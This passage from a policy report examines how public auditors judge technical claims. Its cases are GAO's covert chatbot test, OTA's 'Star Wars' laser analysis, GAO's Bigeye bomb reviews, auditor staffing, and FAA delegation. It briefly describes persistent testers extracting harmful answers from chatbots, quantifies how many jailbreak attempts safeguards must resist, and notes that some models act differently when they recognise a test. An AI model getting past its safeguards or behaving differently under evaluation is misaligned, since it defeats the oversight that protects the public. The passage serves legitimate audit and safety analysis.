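GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and printed their letters in the report. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a persistent tester can extract harmful answers from a chatbot and wrote that it took the finding seriously. It also said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reports. GAO had redacted specific results to prevent misuse but shared its findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News.

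GAO has had trouble before with covert tests that outsiders could not check at first. In 2010 it sent undercover applicants to 15 for-profit colleges and told Congress that all 15 had made deceptive or otherwise questionable statements. The colleges complained, and that November GAO reissued the testimony with some of the examples reworded, but stood by its overall message. Disputes over chatbot tests should be easier to settle because the whole exchange is in writing. GAO has good reason not to publish the transcripts, but if it shows a company its chatbot's answers in confidence, the company can correct GAO's mistakes and fix the fault.

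Google, which makes Gemini, pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release, and all four companies told GAO they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring. Google's point is fair because seven months passed between April and the report's release, and AI companies replace their models faster than that. But a statement that the new model is safer is also a technical claim, and GAO's test gives no evidence for or against it.

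Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were working on the problem, but that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. The study supports that warning well for the models GAO tested. His statement that misuse is a "growing risk" is harder to support from this study alone, because one round of tests cannot show a trend.

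By identifying the platforms only by letter, GAO avoided telling attackers which platform to try for which purpose, and avoided encouraging a ranking that one test per platform could not support. The main result was still clear, because all four platforms produced usable information. But customers cannot find out how each company reacted. Brinsa writes that after the testing, one company suspended the undercover account and two others deleted parts of the chat history. GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards at work or errors.

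GAO could have asked the companies' engineers about the deletions, but it could not have required them to produce the logs. Evaluators at the Commerce Department do get access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In such tests, however, the developer knows who is testing.

Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, has promised a hearing on AI risks. The senators could ask GAO to repeat the test on the companies' current models, using the same two scenarios and time limit. GAO retested the licensing of radioactive material twice. The later tests showed that regulators had begun to catch some fictitious firms, but vendors would still accept a forged license.

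## Judging technology that cannot yet be tested

GAO could test four chatbots because anyone can open an account. Other technical claims concern systems that nobody has built or could try under realistic conditions. On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for research toward "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", explored ways to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in orbit. Lakoff and York's *A Shield in Space?* (1989), a critical history, says that Reagan made the decision without first having specialists in defense technology review it.

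The Pentagon then asked more than 50 scientists and engineers to assess the goal and plan the research, according to the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). In the same month, April 1984, OTA published a background paper on the same technologies, written under contract by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense.

### Counting the lasers

For *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) had full access to classified studies but reasoned mainly from well-known physics. Most of the proposed weapons existed only on paper, so few secret details could have changed his conclusions. He worked out what each weapon would have to do and warned readers not to attach significance to the precise numbers.

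One of his designs used 20-megawatt chemical lasers in orbit, each with a mirror 10 meters across. They would attack Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when the engines are still burning and the warheads are still on board. The calculation has five steps:

1. Even a perfect laser beam spreads. The angle, in radians, is at least about 1.2 times the wavelength divided by the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter, that is 1.2 × 0.0000027 ÷ 10, or about 0.32 millionths of a radian.
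2. At a distance of 4,000 kilometers, the beam makes a spot about 1.3 meters wide. Twenty megawatts spread over that spot delivers about 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimeter.
3. Carter assumed that a missile could absorb 10 kilojoules per square centimeter before it failed, so the laser would have to stay on it for 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 kilometers the spot has a quarter of the area, and 1.7 seconds would be enough.
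4. If Soviet missiles burned for three minutes, like the new American MX, a laser could reach them for about 150 seconds. At an average distance of 2,000 kilometers, it could destroy about 90 of them.
5. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 missiles, which would require some 15 lasers within range. But satellites keep moving, and only about one in 11 would be in position at any moment. The United States would need about 160.

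This assumes that every laser works and can switch instantly from one missile to the next. Carter then changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the basic case | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Twice as many Soviet missiles | 320 |
| All Soviet missiles based in one region | 500 |
| Missiles with shielding that spin in flight | 960 |
| Missiles that burn out much faster | 800 to 1,600 |
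| Lasers 100 times brighter | 20 to 30 |

Faster missiles were a realistic prospect. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25 percent less. That would leave the lasers 20 to 40 seconds. Carter made a small error by comparing this with 200 seconds instead of the 150 he had used before. Using 150, the defense would need roughly 600 to 1,200 satellites, still several times the original fleet.

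The last row of the table shows a case favorable to the program. Carter saw no fundamental reason why engineers could not build an extremely bright chemical laser, and a small fleet of them could have handled the basic threat. But each laser would have been about 10 million times brighter than the one on the Air Force's flying laboratory, and the Soviet Union could still have raised the number needed above 100 by hardening its missiles.

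### Remote, but not impossible

Carter acknowledged that nobody could prove what unknown future technologies would not do, so he asked instead whether a near-perfect defense was likely enough to have a place in national policy. He defined such a defense as one that let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. He called this definition generous, since few people would feel safe behind a defense that let that much through. He found that the program had no explicit technical criteria for judging its own progress.

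He concluded that the prospect was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation", mainly because the Soviet Union could adapt to the shield. It could study the shield and needed to find just one way through, using technology it largely had already, while the Americans would have to stop every kind of attack with devices they had yet to invent. Supporters pointed out that experts had also doubted the atomic bomb and the long-range missile, but the builders of the bomb had to overcome only the laws of nature, not an opponent who could respond. A breakthrough might not help either, because a better laser could also destroy the defense's satellites.

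Commentary (1984) mocked the critics' "large bag of relatively inexpensive tricks", such as spinning a missile or giving it a shiny coat. Carter had assessed these tricks more carefully than the mockery suggests. He estimated that spinning a missile would triple its resistance, but thought a shiny coat would probably lose its luster during the ascent.

He did not judge whether more modest defenses would be worth having. These might protect some missile silos or make a small attack less tempting, even if the program failed to meet the president's goal. Their value depended on contested theories of nuclear war as well as on engineering.

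### The demand to withdraw the paper

Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas had asked for the paper before a hearing on April 25, 1984. On June 4 the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw it. Most of what follows about the dispute comes from *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a hostile account published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. It reports that the Defense Department complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The program's own study team had written a critique, as had Los Alamos National Laboratory and a group of three scientists.

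OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the department's critiques to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it, and he let it stand.

The reviewers were well qualified but not as independent as they could have been. Carter had thanked Kent for his help and had quoted Townes calling a perfect defense "quite impractical". Perry also became chairman of the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory council around that time, according to the office's annual report. But Townes had led two Pentagon task forces on the MX missile and often advised the defense secretary, so he can't be dismissed as an opponent of the military. Gibbons would have had a stronger case if he had included a respected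 supporter of the program among the reviewers, asked for a written answer to each alleged error, and published the answers with the critiques.

### The Heritage Foundation's case

Warner does not describe any of the alleged technical errors. The strongest part of his argument does not depend on them, because a biased process can damage an auditor even when the calculations are right.

He points out that Carter had taken part in a forum run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program. Carter wrote the paper alone, without the advisory panel that a full OTA study would have had. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without approval from OTA's congressional board. Board members received it a day before Pressler released it. Gibbons then read long passages to the Senate committee, and many people mistook Carter's opinion for OTA's official judgment.

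Warner also charges that the paper revealed secrets. An Army official had looked at a draft and warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA did not ask those offices to clear it. A scientist at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, complained that it disclosed unpublished concepts. An internal inquiry found that nobody at the Pentagon had been "deliberately culpable". Carter's paper says that an unclassified account could give a fully adequate picture. That may be true of its conclusions, but it does not settle whether every detail was safe to print.

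OTA could answer some of these criticisms. The paper's preface describes it as a background paper, not a full assessment, and Carter takes sole responsibility for any errors. The congressional board had already ordered a full study, with a panel. Gibbons promised to review the affair carefully, and OTA began working with the Pentagon on a standard clearance procedure. But none of this explains why OTA relied on one author for such a disputed subject, or why Gibbons presented the conclusions so prominently. Warner's best proposal was to print the agency's comments with the report, as GAO does. He also wanted to let advisory panels veto reports, which would have given interested parties a way to suppress findings they disliked.

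The dispute may have made later work harder. In November 1984, after two two-hour briefings, OTA asked the CIA for six publications for its full study. The CIA's internal memo *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984) explains that the agency had no fixed guidelines for OTA, GAO or the Congressional Research Service and decided case by case. It advises having "a respectable rationale" for any refusal. The CIA refused, and OTA objected. The CIA's *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984) shows officials considering whether to refuse again, citing "tightened security", and relays advice that the law OTA had cited did not oblige them to comply. The same file contains a newspaper column attacking OTA over Carter's paper, but this does not prove that the paper was the reason for the refusal.

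### A second study with the program's help

OTA published its full assessment in 1985, when the program was still too new to have a specific design to examine. Congress then passed a law requiring a new study of whether the system was feasible and could survive an attack. It also asked for an analysis of the system's software.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) avoided some weaknesses of Carter's paper. Its 18-member advisory panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin. One member became the program's chief scientist, and the holder of that post was invited to observe. The panel also included Jeremiah Sullivan, who was later the lead author of the physicists' review of the Patriot debate.

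OTA gave Congress a classified report at the end of August 1987. It then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what the public could read, and made little progress until the program office stepped in that November. OTA and the program office rewrote the whole report together, but the department still refused to release the last three chapters, on countermeasures and on attacks against the satellites. OTA published a summary of those chapters' conclusions and their tables of contents, so the public could not read most of the reasoning behind its conclusions on survivability. OTA complained that the refusal "stifles rational public debate".

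By this time the program office was proposing a much less ambitious defense than Reagan's speech had suggested. The first phase would use small rockets in orbit and on the ground to make the result of a Soviet attack harder to predict. OTA estimated that, with very fast progress, the United States could deploy it between 1995 and 2000. This first phase might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads.

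Such a defense could protect more than that range suggests if the defender chose well which warheads to intercept. In one of OTA's examples, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 sites, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 sites and three at each of the other 500. A defender with 1,000 perfect interceptors who fires at random saves about 312 sites. A defender who first protects the sites facing a single warhead, and then as many of the others as possible, saves 666. But this tactic would work only if the sensors could tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had shown that they could. It would also do little for a city, because an attacker can aim at many points within it.

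### Software that would be used once

The computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose thousands of targets, with almost no time for people to intervene. OTA judged that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic failure in the first real battle, which it defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

It reached this judgment by looking at how other large systems had become dependable. The long-distance telephone network did so only after engineers had spent years finding and fixing faults while it was in use. A missile shield would probably be used only once. Engineers could run simulations but had no real data to check the results against, because nobody had observed a mass missile launch, the effects of many nuclear explosions on the sensors, or the enemy's choice of tricks.

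The program office replied that the Navy's Aegis ship defense system and the Minuteman missile had also entered service without complete tests. OTA conceded that both superpowers relied on nuclear forces that they had never tried in war. It also noted that Soviet planners could not be sure the shield would fail, so an unreliable shield might still deter them. The objection is stronger for a system meant to add uncertainty than for one that a country depends on for its survival. OTA accepted that the risk of incomplete testing might be tolerable in the first phase, which would have little effect on the strategic balance.

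Newspapers overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. OTA had called the chance of such a failure "significant", which it explained as large enough to take seriously. That could mean far less than an even chance. A number would have been hard to justify, but without one readers had to guess how likely OTA thought failure was.

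### Satellites under attack

OTA was more cautious about survivability than either side in the public debate. It said that flat statements about whether the satellites could survive were not credible, because the answer depended on the details of American and Soviet weapons and tactics. It still identified the most worrying threat, a nuclear-armed missile fired from the ground at a satellite. A nuclear explosion can destroy a satellite from a distance, so such a missile would not need very precise aim. The Soviet Union had deployed fast nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier, while the American satellites that would have to withstand such weapons did not exist even as prototypes. The program office argued that shielding, maneuvers, decoys and shooting back could together meet the threat.

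OTA also looked for work that the program should have done but hadn't. Neither the program office nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had similar defenses in space, which might reward whichever attacked first. OTA repeatedly asked for an adequate analysis of space mines, satellites that would follow another satellite and explode near it, and concluded that none existed. An auditor can identify such gaps without predicting the future, as GAO later did with the Army's missing Patriot data.

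### How the program turned out

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected OTA's findings in a television interview. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that he was considering advice from a Pentagon panel to replace the planned first phase with a cheaper and much less effective system of ground-based rockets. Shuger's *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* suggested that OTA might already have "shot down" the program. That probably gives OTA too much credit, since the program was also losing its main sponsor as Reagan's term ended.

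The program continued under President George H. W. Bush. Its director was still fighting Congress over money in September 1992, when he blamed a "flawed" analysis by the Congressional Budget Office for misleading members in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* (Cooper, 1992). The Clinton administration renamed the program office in 1993 and concentrated on ground-based defenses, mainly against shorter-range missiles. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* refers to a $30 billion investment. The United States later deployed a small number of ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, but it has never deployed the near-perfect shield that Carter considered remote. In 2025, President Trump revived the plan to put interceptors in orbit.

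This history is consistent with his verdict but does not cleanly test it. Congress gave the program less money than it requested, and OTA noted in 1988 that the program had spent only a fraction of what the Pentagon's advisers thought necessary to judge feasibility. OTA's warning about catastrophic failure also remains untested, because nobody tried the software in a war.

Supporters have a better case against some of the critics' political forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) recalls predictions that the program would set off a major expansion of the arms race. Instead, the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty counts against those forecasts, but it has no bearing on technical questions such as how far a laser beam spreads. When an assessor keeps engineering judgments separate from political ones, as Carter largely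 did, readers can see which were wrong.

### From missile shields to future AI models

An assessor can turn OTA's approach into a procedure. The assessor defines success, lists everything that would have to be true for the claim to hold, and uses established science or past experience to set limits on each condition. The assessor then tests the claim against the opponent's best responses and states what evidence would change the verdict. For the orbiting lasers, that evidence might have been a far brighter beam and proof that the satellites could survive an attack, but a successful laboratory test of a laser would not have been enough.

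Suppose an AI developer says its safeguards will stop its next, more capable model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An auditor could set out what the claim requires before the model exists.

| What has to be true | What limits the claim today | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The filters hold against people who adapt | A determined user can try many times | Attacks on the finished system by outsiders who know how the filters work |
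| Nobody can run the model without the filters | A thief who copied the model could remove them | A realistic attempt to break into the developer's network |
| The developer can measure how dangerous the model is | Some models behave differently when they recognize a test | Close agreement between test results and behavior in ordinary use |

The second condition resembles Carter's point that a missile shield would do nothing about bombers or a bomb on a ship.

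Suppose one attacker can make 10,000 attempts to get past a developer's safeguards, and the developer wants to keep the chance of any success below 1 percent. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the success rate must be no higher than about one in a million. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success. If the developer could reliably cut the attacker off after 100 attempts, a rate of one in 10,000 would be enough, and testers could show it with about 30,000 attempts without a success. Anthropic's 2025 test of its filters found a success rate of 4.4 percent, far above either limit. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true requirement is probably stricter.

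Before training begins, the auditor could therefore tell the developer that modest improvements to the filters will not be enough and that the claim depends heavily on catching repeat attackers. The auditor would then ask for evidence on how often suspended users return under another name.

The third condition is harder to limit because no law sets a maximum for what a more capable model will be able to do, as optics sets a minimum spread for a laser beam. Past trends are a weaker guide, and the verdict may be "unknown". OTA faced a similar problem with the later phases of the missile shield. It wrote that committing to the first phase before anyone had shown that the others would work implied a belief that the remaining problems would be solved, a willingness to accept a defense that would weaken over time, or a hope that the Soviet Union would agree to disarm. A developer that begins training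 a model before it has adequate safeguards is making a similar bet. An auditor can ask the developer to write down which problems it expects to solve, by what date, and what it will do if it fails.

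## Finding staff who can judge the evidence

Carter could work out how far a laser beam would spread because he was a physicist, but few auditors could have done the same. To check technical claims regularly, a public auditor can keep specialists on its permanent staff, hire them for a single study, or borrow them from a laboratory or company. OTA, GAO and the British government have each tried a different mix of these approaches.

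### A small office with thousands of advisers

About two-thirds of the 200 or so staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did research. By OTA's own account, 58 percent of the researchers had PhDs when it closed, which works out at roughly 77 people. About 40 percent of them were temporary, recruited for a study already under way. OTA could therefore take on an unfamiliar subject without keeping a specialist in every field on its payroll.

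A full study went through these steps:

1. OTA's staff talked to a committee's staff before the formal request arrived, then checked that the office had the people to do the work and that interest in it was bipartisan.
2. The director sent a proposal to the congressional board, which decided whether to go ahead.
3. The staff chose an advisory panel, hired contractors to analyze data or write case studies, held workshops and visited sites.
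4. The staff wrote a draft, and outside experts and the panel criticized it.
5. The director approved the final version, and the board authorized its release.

Each study's panel met two or three times. OTA deliberately chose panel members who would disagree and did not ask them to reach agreement, so weapons contractors and their critics could sit on the same panel for the 1988 missile defense study. OTA kept responsibility for the conclusions. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops.

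OTA was fairly cheap. Its budget peaked at $35.1 million in fiscal 1992, in 2019 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its slowness was a bigger drawback. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that too many reports "came well after the decisions had been made". OTA's defenders replied that it also gave committees briefings and memos along the way. But AI companies replace their models within months, so a two-year study of a particular model would probably be finished after its developer had replaced it. The OTA approach is better suited to questions that change slowly, such as whether any filter can withstand a determined attacker.

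In 1979 a Senate subcommittee heard allegations that many of OTA's contracts had run late or over budget. OTA answered that it brought contractors in early to help define the question, and that the contracts changed as the question did. This is a reasonable way to study something new, but the permanent staff have to know enough to tell when a contractor is expanding the work unnecessarily.

### Statisticians inside an audit agency

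GAO had a Program Evaluation and Methodology Division, staffed largely by social scientists and statisticians, who reanalyzed other people's test data. Senator Daniel Inouye was therefore not quite fair when he argued, as Congress debated whether to close OTA, that GAO could not replace it because GAO was made up of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". The division's reviews of the Bigeye bomb show that such staff can evaluate a weapon they could not have designed.

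The Bigeye was a chemical weapon meant to be safer to store than older ones. It carried two nontoxic chemicals that mixed after an aircraft released the bomb, producing the nerve agent VX. The reaction gave off so much heat that it could quickly spoil the VX. The division's first review, GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1986), found that the bomb did not meet its technical specifications, that the test results were inconsistent and that the criteria were ambiguous. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1988) reported that the Defense Department had frequently redefined the criteria or left them loosely defined.

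The division published two more reports in August 1989. The first, GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989), found that the department had checked for a dangerous buildup of pressure with only one test. The department had also classed several tests that failed to produce the agent as "non-tests", which removed them from the count. Some tests are invalid, but, as with TRW's discarded signals, testers have to set the rule for excluding them before they see the results.

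The second report, GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989), covered tests that the Navy and Air Force ran in Utah in 1987 while GAO's staff watched. The Navy's testers concluded that the bomb had failed on accuracy and reliability and had passed only on the density of the agent it left on the ground. GAO noticed that the density standard had been considerably higher in the previous round of tests, and thought the higher standard was more realistic. The testers dropped 57 bombs but could use only 18 of them to judge accuracy.

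GAO's estimate of the bomb's reliability was much lower than the department's because the department had not considered whether the VX was pure enough. GAO compared the laboratory results with the purity that the test plan required, and counted a bomb that made weak agent as a failure. This did not require any knowledge of weapons design. The real figures are classified, but suppose that 90 percent of bombs worked mechanically and 60 percent of those made pure enough VX. The reliability would then be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, whereas ignoring purity would give 90 percent.

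The Defense Department accepted four of the 20 findings in the classified version, partly accepted nine and rejected seven. At the request of the department's inspector general, GAO asked four outsiders to review the dispute and held back its report until they finished. The four were a retired admiral who had run the Navy's aircraft procurement command, a former Pentagon testing official, a vice president of a research institute, and OTA's director, John Gibbons. They heard the department's case and sided with GAO.

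Two of the four had held senior posts on the department's side, so they were harder to dismiss than the reviewers Gibbons had chosen for Carter's paper. Gibbons was a less obvious choice, because the head of GAO sat on OTA's advisory council. Congress barred spending on even small-scale production until the military ran another round of tests, and it told GAO to certify the results.

GAO closed the division in 1996, a year after OTA shut, while Congress was cutting GAO's budget. It later updated the division's 1991 evaluation handbook as *Designing Evaluations*. Auditors can use a handbook to plan a study, but they still need expert staff to argue with the Pentagon about what counts as a failed test.

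### GAO's science team

GAO began to rebuild its technical staff in 2000 and hired its first chief scientist in 2008. It made a larger change in January 2019, when it created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team had 49 people that year and 116 in 2021, according to GAO (2022). In March 2025, GAO expected the team to have 175 people that year, including 42 with PhDs, in fields such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering (GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025)). The team would then be close to OTA's size, with a little over half as many PhDs.

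GAO as a whole has been shrinking since then, from 3,556 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025, according to Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Brown told a House subcommittee that GAO's information technology group had been "particularly hard hit" as almost 200 employees left the agency, and that the losses might delay the start of new work (FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*). The figure of 175 was projected before most of these losses, so the science team may well be smaller now.

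At GAO's average staff cost, the team of 175 people would cost about $39 million a year, not counting contracts or equipment. GAO planned to spend about $736 million on 3,336 staff in fiscal 2026, or about $221,000 each including benefits.

Between 2019 and early 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments, 67 audit reports and 53 two-page explainers, which take about three months each. In 2024 it also answered more than 90 requests from Congress for technical advice, sometimes within a day. This is much faster than OTA usually worked, but a quick reply mostly draws on what the staff already know.

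The team more often describes AI than tests it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, for example, takes its examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting. It found that defenders have trouble with AI security tools partly because the tools are hard to test, and suggested that policymakers expand the environments for testing them. Congress can use that advice, but checking a particular developer's safety claim would require different work.

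### Whether to revive OTA instead

Congress paid for a study of this question just as GAO was setting up the team. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) drew on interviews with 127 people, including members of Congress, former OTA staff and GAO officials. A five-member panel then graded three options on feasibility (how easy the option would be to set up), viability (whether it would last politically without duplicating other work) and desirability (how well it would meet Congress's needs).

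| Option | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add a small science adviser's office | Medium | High | High |

The panel recommended the third option. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members later said they had not evaluated bringing back OTA, because Congress had spent two decades building up GAO for the job. Yet a footnote in the study treats the "new agency" as a refunded OTA. The panel had no performance to judge, so it assumed that the agency would do good work, and admitted that this was generous. It gave the agency a low grade for viability for two reasons. Congress can write laws without such an agency's work, which would leave it as politically vulnerable as OTA had been, and three agencies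 in the same field might duplicate each other's work. The study is therefore better evidence of what Congress would fund than of which arrangement produces better analysis.

Some interviewees doubted that GAO could do this work. They thought that auditors measure an agency's past work against a standard, while a technology assessment has to look ahead and weigh alternatives. GAO's officials answered that the agency had started out checking vouchers and had since successfully taken on new kinds of work. The panel did not find the two jobs incompatible, but it recommended a separate group within the science team for forward-looking studies. GAO (2019) had already planned to assign some staff mainly to technology assessments and to write separate methods for them.

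The complaint about audit culture is weaker for AI safety claims. When a developer says that its filters stopped 95 percent of attacks, or that it followed its own framework, someone has to look back at what happened and compare it with a standard, and an auditor's habits would help with that.

A more practical weakness is that no statute specifically directs GAO to do technology assessments. Congress has given its instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* favors a failed bill that would have provided explicit authority and a separate line in the budget. A separate line would keep GAO from using the team's resources to fill gaps elsewhere in the agency, but it would also make the team's funding easy for a hostile committee to cut, as OTA's was.

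### Borrowed experts and their conflicts of interest

GAO has long relied on outside experts for knowledge its own staff lack. For its first technology assessment, in 2002, it used a standing contract with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, to bring together 35 experts on fingerprint scanners, face recognition and similar tools for border control. It can also take in university researchers on temporary assignments and work with federally funded research centers. Experts from four national laboratories helped it assess the radiation detector tests.

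Asking the National Academies for a full study is slower. The National Academy of Public Administration found that arranging the contract alone can take a year. National Academies panels also aim for consensus, which lends weight to findings all members share but may hide disagreements Congress would want to know about. OTA's panels were better at showing Congress where experts disagreed.

The people who know most about a technology have often worked for the company that makes it, and may hope to again. Public bodies have dealt with this conflict of interest in several ways. The law barred OTA's director and deputy director from holding any other job, or any role in an organization that OTA had a contract with. OTA allowed interested parties on its panels, but balanced them against each other and wrote the conclusions itself. GAO sends each technology assessment to reviewers from industry,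 universities, government and nonprofits. Under the Yellow Book, auditors who rely on a specialist should consider that person's independence as well as their qualifications.

Balance works best when there are many experts with different employers. This is harder for frontier AI, because relatively few people have trained or attacked the most capable models, and many of them own shares in a developer. An auditor could ask a former employee of a developer to explain how a test works but let someone else decide whether the developer passed it.

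Some of the expertise an AI audit needs has little to do with AI. A virologist at a national laboratory can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous without knowing how a model produced it. Similarly, GAO had a bomb squad commander help check the plans in its covert chatbot test. An auditor can find such people outside the AI industry, which makes their independence easier to protect.

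### What Britain pays its AI evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, launched by the British government in 2023, is the best evidence on whether a public body can hire people who understand frontier models. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute has about 200 staff, according to a 2026 advertisement for a director, and describes more than 100 of its staff as technical. Its leaders have included former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an advertisement for its Misuse Red Team, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

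The British government attracted technical staff to its AI Security Institute partly by paying them more than it pays other civil servants. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. A 2025 advertisement, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, offered £145,000 at one level, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 allowance. The allowance took the job outside the usual pay framework for the government's digital staff. In 2026 the institute's *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000 for someone to run technical projects.

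Leading AI developers still pay experienced researchers much more, especially when their shares do well. The institute competes by offering influence over policy and work on risks that its recruits care about. This evidently persuades some people to join, but they may not stay. A hundred people on the £145,000 package would cost £14.5 million a year, which is a small sum for a national government. Ministers may find it harder to defend paying a young engineer more than a senior official.

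Citizenship rules can also reduce the number of people an auditor can hire. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some jobs require a security clearance. Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California could therefore start testing models but might wait years to see the most sensitive intelligence about who wants to misuse them.

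The institute is part of the government and advertises its direct line to the prime minister's office, whereas GAO works for the legislature. The institute is therefore not an auditor in the sense that GAO is, but it does show that skilled people will work for the state.

### How much an auditor has to know

The table compares the staffing models. The cost of the science team is the estimate given above.

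| Model | Cost | Speed | Technical skill | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | $35.1 million a year at its peak, in 2019 prices | One to two years for a full study | High, and adjusted for each study | Temporary staff and advisers with a stake; a Congress that can end its funding |
| GAO's evaluation division | Part of GAO's budget | About two years from the Bigeye tests to the final report | Strong on statistics and test design | GAO could close it |
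| GAO's science team | About $39 million a year for 175 people | Three months for an explainer; under nine months for one audit with laboratory tests | Broad, with little published testing of AI models | No budget line of its own |
| National Academies | Varies by study | Up to a year to arrange a contract, then the study | Very high | Federal agencies pay for most of the work |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £145,000 for one advertised technical job | Permanent staff can begin without a new contract | High, and specific to frontier models | It is part of the government, and its leaders include former AI company staff |

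The UK institute shows that a public body can hire people who are good enough to check frontier developers, although skeptics often argue that all such people will work for a developer instead. Private auditors can at least match some of the developers' pay. GAO may still struggle to compete for these people, because it is losing staff and has no published equivalent of the British allowance.

The usual reply is that auditors can know less than the developer's engineers, as long as they know enough to hire the right specialists, ask them the right question and notice a poor answer. GAO did this in 2023 when it bought 12 prenatal supplements and paid an accredited laboratory to measure the nutrients. Eleven did not fully match their labels. The auditors had to choose the products and know what was on the labels, but they did not have to run the instruments. The Bigeye reviews also support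 this view, because anyone who read the test plan closely could see that the department had left out purity.

When GAO reviewed the Patriot videos, it left the technical analysis to outside experts, although a staff member who had studied undergraduate physics might have seen that the footage put a lower limit on the distance of each miss. An auditor who can't repeat the central calculation has to choose which expert to believe, and may choose by reputation.

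Repeating part of the work in an AI audit need not take many people. Suppose specialists run 200 tests on a model and report that none of its answers was dangerous, but they have misjudged 20 of them. If the auditor's own staff reread 30 answers chosen at random, they have about a 97 percent chance of coming across at least one of the misjudged answers. They would need a subject expert working with them and a few weeks at most.

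Rereading the model's answers would not reveal that the specialists had given up too soon. Even if every answer was scored correctly, a more persistent tester might have got something dangerous out of the model. To judge this, the auditor needs at least one person who has spent a lot of time trying to get models to do things they would not do at first.

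## Auditing a regulator that relies on the company

GAO's staff examined the evidence on the Patriot and the Bigeye bomb themselves, but when a regulator already oversees a company, a public auditor more often checks the regulator. This second-level audit needs fewer engineers, but the auditor learns about the product mostly from the regulator's files. The inspector general (IG) of the Department of Transportation (DOT) has audited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) this way for years. The IG published one of these audits while the FAA was reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an older airliner. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

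### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA approves aircraft designs and certifies that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. Federal law lets it delegate much of this work to companies' own staff, who make findings on its behalf. The practice dates from 1956, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). In 2005 the FAA combined several versions of it into one program, Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA approves a company, which then supervises the employees who do the delegated work. A Boeing engineer can therefore decide for the FAA whether a Boeing design meets the FAA's rules.

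In 2015 the FAA had about 950 engineers and inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, about 80 of which had this authority. One aircraft maker approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing alone later had 1,500 delegates, so the FAA would have had to more than double its technical workforce to replace them. The FAA told the IG that aircraft production would be "unacceptably delayed" without the program. That is hard to dispute, so an auditor can more usefully ask whether the FAA would notice if a delegate got something important wrong.

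### The warning in 2015

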